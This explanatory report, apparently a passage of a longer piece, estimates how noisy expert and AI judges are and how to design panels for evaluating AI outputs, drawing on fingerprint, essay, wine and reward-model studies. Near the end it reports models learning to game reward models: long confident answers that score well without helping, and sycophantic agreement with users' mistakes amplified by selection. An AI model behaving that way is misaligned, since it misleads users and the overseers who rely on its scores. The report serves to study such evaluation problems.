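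Measuring c requires items with known answers, and researchers have mostly measured it in AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine AI models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The models' errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and five of them would have been nearly as good. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

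People did better in the same study. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which implies an error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. The labels were probably less independent than that, because the right answer was whatever most people chose, so a mistake that most of them shared counted as correct. Kohli also drew the ten labels at random from the pooled answers instead of following individuals. Doctors who attended the same medical schools may share more of their errors than these general annotators did.

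Judges of different kinds should share fewer errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that three leading models from different companies were each right on 91–93% of comparisons, but their errors correlated at 0.56, making the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three leading models alone reached 93.3%, so the extra independence did not make up for the weaker models' mistakes. On a second set of comparisons, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did best.

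A panel can be useful even when its effective number of independent judges is low. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 AI judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, but the panel was more accurate than any of its members. In Kohli's tests, however, the best single model matched or beat the panel.

### More judges or more items

Panels can also make researchers overconfident when they compare two AI systems. If ten judges each compare the same 100 pairs of outputs, there are 1,000 votes but only 100 pairs. Hossain and colleagues drew thousands of such samples. In the worst-affected category, treating the votes as independent produced a statistically significant difference in 79% of samples, while treating each pair as one observation produced one in 52%. A researcher who has three doctors grade 100 replies should count 100 observations, not 300.

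A fixed number of verdicts usually gives a better estimate of a system's average quality when spread over more items. Suppose real differences between replies account for 34% of the variance in one judge's scores and independent noise for the other 66%. With 300 verdicts, the standard error would be 0.075 (in units of one judge's standard deviation) with three judges on each of 100 replies, and 0.058 with one judge on each of 300. The replies must go to judges at random, or a severe judge could end up with most of one system's output. When the verdict on a particular item matters, such as whether to send a legal memo to a client, only more judges for that item will help.

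### Pooled verdicts on fingerprints

Fingerprint comparison can test panels of human experts because the correct answers are known. *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis* (Tangen, Kent and Searston, 2020) tested 36 professional examiners and 36 novices on the same 48 pairs of prints. In half the pairs, both prints came from the same finger. For the rest, the researchers searched a database of about 67 million prints to find prints from different fingers that were as similar as possible. Participants had 20 seconds for most pairs.

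Working alone, the experts recognised 71% of the true matches and wrongly declared a match for 8.5% of the other pairs. The researchers then simulated groups by randomly combining the individual answers and taking the majority verdict. Pooling reduced the experts' missed matches by up to 12 percentage points and their false matches by up to 8. Groups of nine achieved most of the gain.

If the examiners' errors had been independent and the pairs equally hard, a majority vote of nine would have found about 91% of the true matches. The real groups never found more than about 83%. For roughly four of the 24 matching pairs, then, most of the experts gave the wrong answer, so adding experts could not correct it. Similarly, in the handwriting study, the most common verdict on one set of twins' writing was wrong.

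Pooling novices' judgments did not reduce their false matches. Novices working alone declared a match for half the pairs of prints from different fingers, and groups of 35 did no better. On the few pairs with no time limit, single novices were wrong 60% of the time and groups of three 79% of the time. A majority vote amplifies the way most voters lean, so it improves accuracy when most of them lean toward the right answer but adds errors when most are misled.

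Groups of three experts made no false matches when there was no time limit, but this is weak evidence. Individual experts made only two false matches in 72 decisions (2.8%), and a group of three could have been wrong only if both fell on the same pair. The experts also worked alone, without knowing that anyone would pool their answers. Tangen and colleagues warn that experts might take less care if they expected others to catch their mistakes.

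Panels also make the result depend less on which experts happen to receive a case. In *Pooling decisions decreases variation in response bias and accuracy*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues found that pooling five experts' decisions cut the variation in how many true cases they detected by 52% for breast cancer, 54% for skin cancer and 41% for fingerprints.

### Ways of combining verdicts

The rule for combining verdicts determines which errors a panel reduces. The table applies four rules to examiners with the individual rates from the fingerprint experiment. It assumes that all pairs are equally hard and that the examiners' errors are independent, so real panels would gain less.

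| A match counts if | True matches found | False matches declared |
|---|---|---|
| One examiner declares it | 71% | 8.5% |
| Both of two examiners declare it | 50% | 0.7% |
| At least two of three examiners declare it | 80% | 2.0% |
| At least one of three examiners declares it | 98% | 23% |

Only the majority rule reduces both kinds of error. The last rule might suit a search for dangerous AI replies, where missing one does far more harm than a false alarm. Another expert could then review the flagged replies.

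Many fingerprint laboratories use a modified form of the second rule, in which a second examiner verifies the first examiner's matches. This can remove false matches but cannot recover a true match that the first examiner missed. It also works much less well if the verifier knows the first verdict, as verifiers of vocational certificates usually did. If verifiers independently examined every case, false matches would fall from 8.5% to 0.7%, but if they examined only one in five and approved the rest, the rate would fall only to 6.9%.

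Tangen and colleagues compared the majority rule with following the most confident or the most experienced examiner in each group. All three rules outperformed individual experts, and the majority rule performed best.

However, a majority does not always beat the best judge. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. If one is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right only 79% of the time. The Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* describes the same pattern in more than 20,000 cancer diagnoses, where groups outperformed their best member only if the members were similarly accurate. But organisers need a known-answer test to identify the best judge. Seniority is a rough but sometimes good substitute for that test. In the essay study, the principal examiner's marks correlated with coursework at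 0.61, which was higher than the correlation for the averaged marks of two ordinary examiners but lower than for the averaged marks of 17.

Panels usually combine numerical scores using the mean, the median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest scores. Suppose five doctors give a reply 8, 7, 7, 6 and 1. The mean is 5.8, the trimmed mean 6.7 and the median 7. The median is the best summary if the 1 was a slip, but it leaves out the panel's most important score if that doctor was the only one to notice a wrong dose. Organisers should look into a score like this before they choose an average that ignores it.

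The median also wastes information when there are no outliers. When errors are normally distributed, the median of five judges is about as precise as the mean of 3.5 judges. In practice the difference can be small. Benton and Gallacher found that the mean of 17 examiners' marks correlated with coursework at 0.660, and the median at 0.646.

Averages and majorities can also rank the same items differently, as *On linear wine score aggregators and the preservation of group preferences* (2018) shows for wine. Suppose two judges each give wine A 16 points and wine B 15, while a third gives A 12 and B 18. B wins 48 to 44 on points, although two of the three judges prefer A. The totals are the better guide if the third judge's six-point gap reflects a real difference, and the majority is better if that judge just uses more of the scale.

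### Scoring before discussing

Discussion can make a panel less accurate by making its judges' errors less independent. Suppose three judges have independent errors of equal size. The first announces a score, and the other two each move halfway towards it. The first judge's error now has most of the weight in the panel's average, which is only as accurate as the average of two independent judges. If the other two adopt the first score completely, the average is only as accurate as one judge. In both cases the scores are closer together than before, so anyone who used agreement to measure accuracy would wrongly conclude that the discussion had helped.

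Discussion can also correct mistakes. If one lawyer notices that a memo cites an invented case, the others will rightly lower their scores when they hear about it. Averaging the original scores would give that discovery too little weight.

*Collective intelligence increases diagnostic accuracy in a general practice setting* (Blanchard et al., 2024) distinguishes talking until a group reaches consensus from pooling independent judgements. The fingerprint results concern only pooling, so they don't show how a group of examiners would do if they talked first. Researchers in *TASTE* reached agreement after discussion, but nobody knows whether their revised scores were more accurate.

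Under the California State Fair's procedure, judges rate each wine before and after discussion, which keeps most of the benefits of both independent rating and discussion. Organisers who save both sets of scores can measure agreement from the first set and see what the discussion changed. If they included some items with known answers, they could also count how often judges moved towards or away from the right answer. This would directly test whether discussion helps, and it would cost little more than the panel itself.

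### Paired comparison

Asking judges which of two items is better removes differences in severity. In the earlier example, Judge A scored the four memos two points higher than Judge C on average, but that leniency applied equally to both memos in any pair. Both judges would choose memo 1 over memo 3. Pattern differences remain, so Judge A would still choose memo 1 over memo 2, while Judge C would choose memo 2.

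A statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. In Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, the model is:

log odds that A beats B = quality of A − quality of B

If A is one unit better than B, judges should prefer A 73% of the time, and if A is two units better, 88%. The model estimates the quality scores that best fit all the results, so judges don't have to compare every possible pair. The study used 564 geography essays, which make 158,766 pairs. Its 23 teachers and examiners made about 150 comparisons each, so each essay appeared in roughly 12 comparisons.

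The study reports a reliability of 0.97 for the resulting order, and an earlier project in design and technology reported 0.95. Both used adaptive pairing, in which a computer pairs essays that seem close in quality, because comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one has an obvious answer and adds little information. The first round pairs essays at random, the next few match essays with the same number of wins, as in a chess tournament, and later rounds match essays by their estimated quality.

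Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can inflate the reliability figure, giving values above 0.8 even for random data, where the true reliability is zero. This can happen, for example, when an essay wins its first few comparisons by luck and is then paired mostly with other early winners. It is seldom paired with the early losers, which might have beaten it, so the gap between the two groups looks real. Kimbell (2022), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, accepted that critics had found a problem with the adaptive part of the method.

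In a check with real judges, one group of examiners compared the 150 English essays in adaptively chosen pairs and another group compared them in random pairs. The reported reliability was 0.97 for the adaptive pairs and 0.72 for the random ones, but the scores from random pairs agreed better with the pupils' other results. Benton and Gallacher also compared both methods with ordinary marks, both uncorrected and corrected for each examiner's average and spread.

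| Method | Examiner time per essay | Correlation with English coursework | Correlation with English literature results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 7 minutes | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, corrected | 7 minutes | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average of two marks | 14 minutes | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Average of two marks, corrected | 14 minutes | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Adaptive pairs | 25 minutes | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Random pairs | 24 minutes | 0.57 | 0.61 |

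Correcting single marks took no extra examiner time and did as well as the adaptive pairs. Two corrected marks did at least as well as random pairs and took about 60% as much examiner time. The differences between the better methods are small given a sample of about 120 pupils, and the marking times are rough estimates from a questionnaire.

Benton and Gallacher then tested whether judges make better decisions when they see two essays side by side. For each pair in the random study, they replaced the judge's choice with whichever essay an examiner had given the higher mark. These artificial comparisons predicted the pupils' other results about as well as the real ones (0.56 and 0.65). Paired comparison therefore seems to work better than a single mark because it collects many judgements of each essay and removes differences in examiners' severity, both of which are possible with ordinary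 scores.

Paired comparison may still suit work that is hard to score, such as a design, and each judgement was quicker than marking an essay. But it can introduce bias, since all nine of Kohli's AI judges tended to favour whichever answer came first. Varying the order can stop this from helping one system, but it cannot remove a grader's general preference for AI or human work when every pair contains one of each, as in *GDPval*.

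Comparisons also produce only a ranking. The best of 100 replies to patients may still be unsafe, and the worst may be acceptable. To set a pass mark, organisers could include a few replies that experts have already judged barely acceptable and check which of the others rank above them.

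## An estimate of the noise in expert judgement of AI work

Few studies test experts' accuracy on AI work, so an estimate has to start from how closely two judges agree. With a few assumptions, a developer can use their rate of agreement to estimate the share of mistakes to expect when experts choose between outputs.

### From known answers to taste

The table sorts AI work by how much of it a judge can check. Reliability (r) is the expected correlation between two judges' scores for the same outputs, rounded to the nearest 0.05.

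| Kind of work | Low r | High r | Source of the low figure | Source of the high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking an answer against a reference | 0.60 | 0.95 | Physicians marking clinical answers | Markers of the electricians' exam |
| Looking for a feature defined in advance | 0.60 | 0.80 | Students rating how much a reply explained about technology | The same students rating how far a reply treated delusions as a clinical problem |
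| Comparing finished professional work | 0.30 | 0.60 | *GDPval* graders, corrected for chance | The same graders, with their agreement converted to a correlation |
| Rating advice to patients | 0.10 | 0.55 | Psychiatrists rating boundaries | Raters of audiology consultations |
| Judging by taste | 0.20 | 0.35 | Designers ranking AI images | Wine judges |

The reliability of marking a single answer against a reference is probably near the bottom of its range. The electricians' markers did better partly because each total covered 26 questions, which averaged out some of their errors.

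Changing the question can also raise experts' agreement and move work up the table. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), six trained reviewers looked for defined features in AI counselling replies and reached a kappa of 0.62 to 0.72, far above the psychiatrists' figures for overall qualities such as boundaries. The comparison slightly overstates the reviewers' agreement, because for some features the study counted neighbouring scores as the same.

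The range for professional work comes from two readings of the same 71% agreement in *GDPval*. The low figure subtracts chance agreement, on the assumption that graders prefer the human's work 70% of the time. But this correction understates how similar two graders' impressions are, because graders who both find two documents nearly equal can still choose different ones. If impressions follow a bell curve, nobody calls a tie and each side wins half the time, then:

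agreement on a pair = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

Agreement of 71% then implies an r of about 0.61. The graders did call ties, so the truth probably lies between the two figures.

Some professional judgements may fall below this range. Baig and colleagues estimate that the researchers who compared AI safety proposals agreed 53% of the time before discussion, which is little better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% for preferences the researchers felt strongly about. It reached 77% only when the team kept just the pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five.

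The low figure for taste comes from Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), whose collection of design judgements is also called *TASTE*. Two groups of five professional designers ranked posters, logos and other images from four AI image generators. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.19, which is roughly how much people agree about sushi or films. They agreed more clearly on typography and layout than on colour harmony. But when they flagged content that the prompt had not asked for, alpha was only 0.14 to 0.17. Most of them disagreed about whether a fault was minor or not a fault, and the share of images they marked as having a major fault ranged from 3% to 26%.

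### How much of the noise would recur

All these figures describe agreement between judges. Two recent studies also repeated items to see how well judges agreed with themselves. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), an Italian and a German annotator rated spoken descriptions of video for blind audiences, some written by people and some by AI. On overall quality, their kappas with their own earlier ratings were 0.72 and 0.80. On whether a description had a "contextual gap", kappa was 0.04. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026), one annotator scored pairs of AI texts for demographic bias without knowing which pairs were repeats. The annotator gave repeated pairs exactly the same score 54% of the time and a score within one point 86% of the time.

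Three annotators provide only weak evidence, but the self-consistency of their overall ratings of audio descriptions is similar to what Ashton found in professions other than wine, where it was at least 0.70. If experts on AI work have a self-consistency of 0.75 and an agreement of 0.34, then 41% of the variation in one judge's scores is stable personal preference and 25% is variation from one occasion to the next.

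### Choosing between outputs

To turn reliability into mistakes, suppose that each score is true quality plus noise, that both follow a bell curve, and that everything the judges share is true quality. A single score then correlates with true quality at √r, and so does the difference between two scores with the true difference. The chance that both differences point the same way is:

chance of ranking two random outputs correctly = 1/2 + arcsin(√r) ÷ π

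At the wine judges' reliability of 0.34, √r is 0.58, its arcsine is 0.62 radians, and the chance is 70%. Averaging the scores of eight such judges with independent errors raises the reliability to 0.80 and the chance to 85%.

| Reliability of one judge | One judge ranks two outputs correctly | Average of three judges does | One judge's share of the possible gain from picking the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
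| 0.10 | 60% | 67% | 32% |
| 0.20 | 65% | 73% | 45% |
| 0.34 | 70% | 78% | 58% |
| 0.60 | 78% | 86% | 77% |
| 0.80 | 85% | 91% | 89% |
| 0.95 | 93% | 96% | 97% |

If self-consistency is 0.75, as assumed above, averaging two verdicts by the same judge would raise the 70% only to 71%, while adding a second judge would raise it to 75%.

The 70% is an average over easy and hard pairs. The same judge ranks two outputs correctly 84% of the time if they differ by two standard deviations of true quality, and 55% of the time if they differ by a quarter of a standard deviation.

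These chances are too high if the judges share a bias. In the earlier example, where 0.10 of the 0.34 came from a shared liking for dark wines, one judge would be right 66% of the time instead of 70%, and eight judges would be right 77% of the time instead of 85%. Adding more judges could not raise the figure above 82%.

Developers often ask a judge to pick the best of several outputs. In a random set of ten, the best is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean, and a perfect judge would always find it. A judge with a reliability of 0.34 picks the output with the highest score, but part of that score is luck, so the chosen output is on average only 0.90 standard deviations better than the mean. This is 58% of the possible gain. The percentage is the square root of the reliability, so it is the same for any number of outputs.

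A developer who can collect 80 verdicts could have eight judges each score the same ten outputs, or have one judge score 80 outputs. Picking the top-scoring output gives an expected gain of about 1.4 standard deviations either way, because having more outputs to choose from makes up for the noisier scores of a single judge. But a larger set is also more likely to include an output that suits the judge's bias.

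### Training a model on noisy verdicts

Developers also use verdicts to train models. Judges typically choose the better of two outputs, and a program called a reward model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If each pair goes to one judge with a reliability of 0.34, about 30% of the reward model's training examples will have the worse output marked as better. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 20% to 40% for real data.

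Random errors weaken the preference that the reward model learns but don't reverse it. If everyone would prefer answer A to answer B, and one verdict in five is wrong at random, a reward model with plenty of data will learn that A wins 80% of the time, and will still rank A first.

Errors do more harm when data is limited. Wang and colleagues reversed some of the labels in a set of conversations, trained reward models on them, and had each reward model pick the best of 20 answers. For one small language model, the chosen answer beat an ordinary answer 80% of the time with no added errors, 78% with a fifth of the labels reversed and 70% with two fifths reversed. For a smaller model the figures were 63%, 56% and 44%, so at the highest error rate the chosen answer was worse than an ordinary one. Another AI model decided which answer won, so the percentages measure that model's preferences.

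They also found a partial remedy. Standard training gives the most weight to examples that the reward model gets badly wrong, many of which are mislabelled. Giving these examples little weight raised one win rate from 69% to 78% when 40% of the labels were reversed. This correction treats errors as random reversals, so it can't remove a bias that most judges share.

A developer may not notice the damage. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that reversing 10% of labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu also reversed half of the labels, which leaves no information in them. Using the resulting reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers did not improve quality, as measured by a reward model trained on the original labels. But the scores the corrupted model gave its chosen answers kept rising as it had more to choose from.

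The harm errors do also depends on which pairs they fall on. Reversing the 30% of pairs that were closest in quality nearly destroyed what Wu's reward models learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm. Real errors cluster on unclear cases, according to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026). But Wu's test is harsher than real noise, because it reversed all of the closest pairs, and judges who can't tell two answers apart will still get about half of such pairs right.

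Differences in how severely raters judge seem to matter less. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model's average accuracy on one test was 84% without systematic shifts in the ratings and between 81% and 85% with them. Accuracy fell gradually as random errors became more common.

### How AI work differs from wine, signatures and trades

Rival AI outputs may be closer in quality than the items in older studies. If the true differences between outputs were half as large and the judges' noise stayed the same, a reliability of 0.34 would fall to 0.11, and the chance of ranking two outputs correctly would fall from 70% to 61%.

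AI and human work are already hard to tell apart in some fields. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists rated human-written summaries only slightly above AI ones and recognised 64% of the human-written ones. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues asked new experts to review work by GPT-5 that had been judged worse than a professional's. In 23% of these ratings, they preferred the AI's work.

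*FFE-Hallu* (2026), a test of Persian idioms, attributes lower agreement on stronger models' answers to their more plausible mistakes. Its figures support this only before correcting for chance agreement. On one task, two annotators agreed on 94% of a weaker model's answers and 91.5% of a stronger model's, but kappa, which makes that correction, rose from 0.58 to 0.84. Verdicts on better AI are therefore not always noisier. Still, a developer comparing two strong systems, or two versions of one, has good reason to lower the estimate of agreement, because the outputs are close in quality.

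Fluent writing can also hide faults. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) points out that before generative AI, polished prose usually took education and effort. Readers could therefore treat polish as a sign of care, but people can now produce it using AI with almost no effort. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), fluent wording and citations hid factual errors from the people evaluating AI answers.

Experts miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's scores for teaching videos after the researchers had made some of the scores wrong. The experts detected 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. Seeing the AI's score may have influenced them, so experts who judge without one might do better.

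People may also be bad at reporting their own reasons. Wu asked 50 online participants to choose the better of two AI replies and then explain the choice, but sometimes showed them the rejected reply as if they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap in only 9% of 200 trials. One praised the substituted reply as "specific and accurate" although it contained factual errors. The participants were not experts, who might remember their choices better, but the result is a reason not to treat a written justification as proof that a verdict was careful.

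If fluent text misleads all the judges in the same way, it lowers their accuracy without lowering r, and the chances in the table are too optimistic. Wine judging has no close equivalent, although wine forgers try to hide faults.

The evidence on fatigue is mixed. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators gave longer runs of identical labels in later batches, and their agreement fell most steeply in the same batches. This suggests they were paying less attention, though they were labelling sentiment, not grading AI work. The seven readers in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) each compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories. One read unusually fast but at a steady pace, so this reader didn't rush towards the end, though their attention may still have declined.

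An expert's judgements can also shift from one day to another. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled phrases in research papers. On 80 hidden repeats, one gave the same label 61 times and the other 67 times. One of them called 5.6% of phrases from 2026 papers annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another labelled on a different day, with no rise within either batch. Long projects therefore probably make experts somewhat less reliable, but short sessions should limit the loss.

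The largest difference is that developers can train an AI system on the verdicts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes models that learned to write long, confident answers that scored well but were no more helpful.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example that shows how this can happen. A system produces three kinds of answer:

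| Answer | How often it occurs | True quality | Score from a flawed reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

A random answer has an average quality of 0.74. If the reward model picks the best of ten answers, it usually picks A, and average quality rises to 0.81. With 100 answers, there is at least one C 87% of the time, and C always scores highest, so average quality falls to 0.47, which is worse than picking at random.

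Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026) looked for such a flaw in real reward models. They took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set increased agreement with the user's mistake on those questions and reduced it on the others. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worst when the person who asked the question also judges the replies, but they did not test this.

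*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training on feedback raised the share of replies with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but also made misleading language more common. So if a panel's verdicts are used to train a system, the panel may overrate that system, even if the experts agree with each other as much as before.

Most of these differences make AI work harder to judge than the agreement figures imply. For advice or professional writing from two good systems, a reasonable working estimate of one expert's reliability is 0.2 to 0.4, which means the expert ranks two outputs correctly 65% to 72% of the time. The true percentage could be lower if experts share a bias. For a narrow, well-defined question, it could be nearly 80% or more.

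### A plan for 200 outputs

Suppose a developer has 200 AI replies to patients and 100 hours of work from five doctors. Each verdict takes six minutes, slightly longer than the median of 5.2 minutes for the readers who compared pairs of AI stories.

| Task | Verdicts per doctor | Total verdicts | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice and discussion | – | – | 10 |
| 200 replies, three doctors each | 120 | 600 | 60 |
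| Blind repeats | 30 | 150 | 15 |
| Control items | 30 | 150 | 15 |
| Total | 180 | 900 | 100 |

Ten hours is a small allowance for training, and a new rubric may need more. The project that looked for defined features in counselling replies spent 55 of its 218 expert hours on calibration and training.

Using three doctors per reply is a compromise between accuracy and time. If one doctor's reliability is 0.34, three doctors rank two replies correctly 78% of the time. A fourth doctor would raise that to 81% but take another 20 hours, which are better spent on repeats and control items.

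Five doctors can form ten groups of three. If each group scores 20 replies, every pair of doctors will score 60 of the same replies, enough to estimate how harshly each doctor scores relative to the others and correct for it. The result will still depend partly on which five doctors took part. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that allowing for raters' individual habits raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 in one dataset. Few expert panels could be that large. In simulations of image labelling, *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) reported that the benefit of extra raters levelled off after about six to eight.

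The repeats should come at least a week after the originals, mixed in with new replies. With 150 repeats, the developer can estimate the doctors' typical occasion variation to within about 6%, and each individual doctor's variation to within about 13%. If the doctors mostly repeat their own scores but disagree with one another, the developer should look for an ambiguous question or conflicting standards. If they often change their own scores, shorter sessions or more doctors per reply would help more.

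Half of the 30 control items should contain a planted error, such as a wrong dose, and half should be sound replies that other doctors have verified. Planted errors would make up about 8% of what each doctor reads. If real errors are much rarer, the doctors will probably miss more of them in normal use than in the test. All five doctors should see the same control items so the developer can check whether they miss the same errors. With 15 planted errors, the five doctors would have 75 chances in total to catch an error. If they miss 40%, the margin of error is at least 11 percentage points either way.

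Each doctor could work in nine two-hour sessions, with the replies in a different random order for each doctor. The doctors should not have written the questions.

The first few sessions will give a rough estimate of r, which may change the plan. If r is near 0.10, three doctors will rank two replies correctly only 67% of the time, so the developer should stop and rewrite the question. If r is 0.60, two doctors per reply are enough to rank them correctly 83% of the time, which frees 20 hours. The developer should measure r on the system under test, because it may differ between systems. Jafari and colleagues found that the psychiatrists' scores for boundaries were on average 0.92 points from their mean for GPT-5's replies and 0.76 for Grok-4's.

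Work that takes longer to review needs a different plan. Graders in *GDPval* took an average of 109 minutes to review a piece of work for the first time. At that pace, one verdict on each of 200 outputs would take 363 hours, and the 90 hours left after training would be enough for only 49 verdicts. To estimate a system's average quality, the developer could get one verdict on each of 40 outputs and use the other nine for second opinions.
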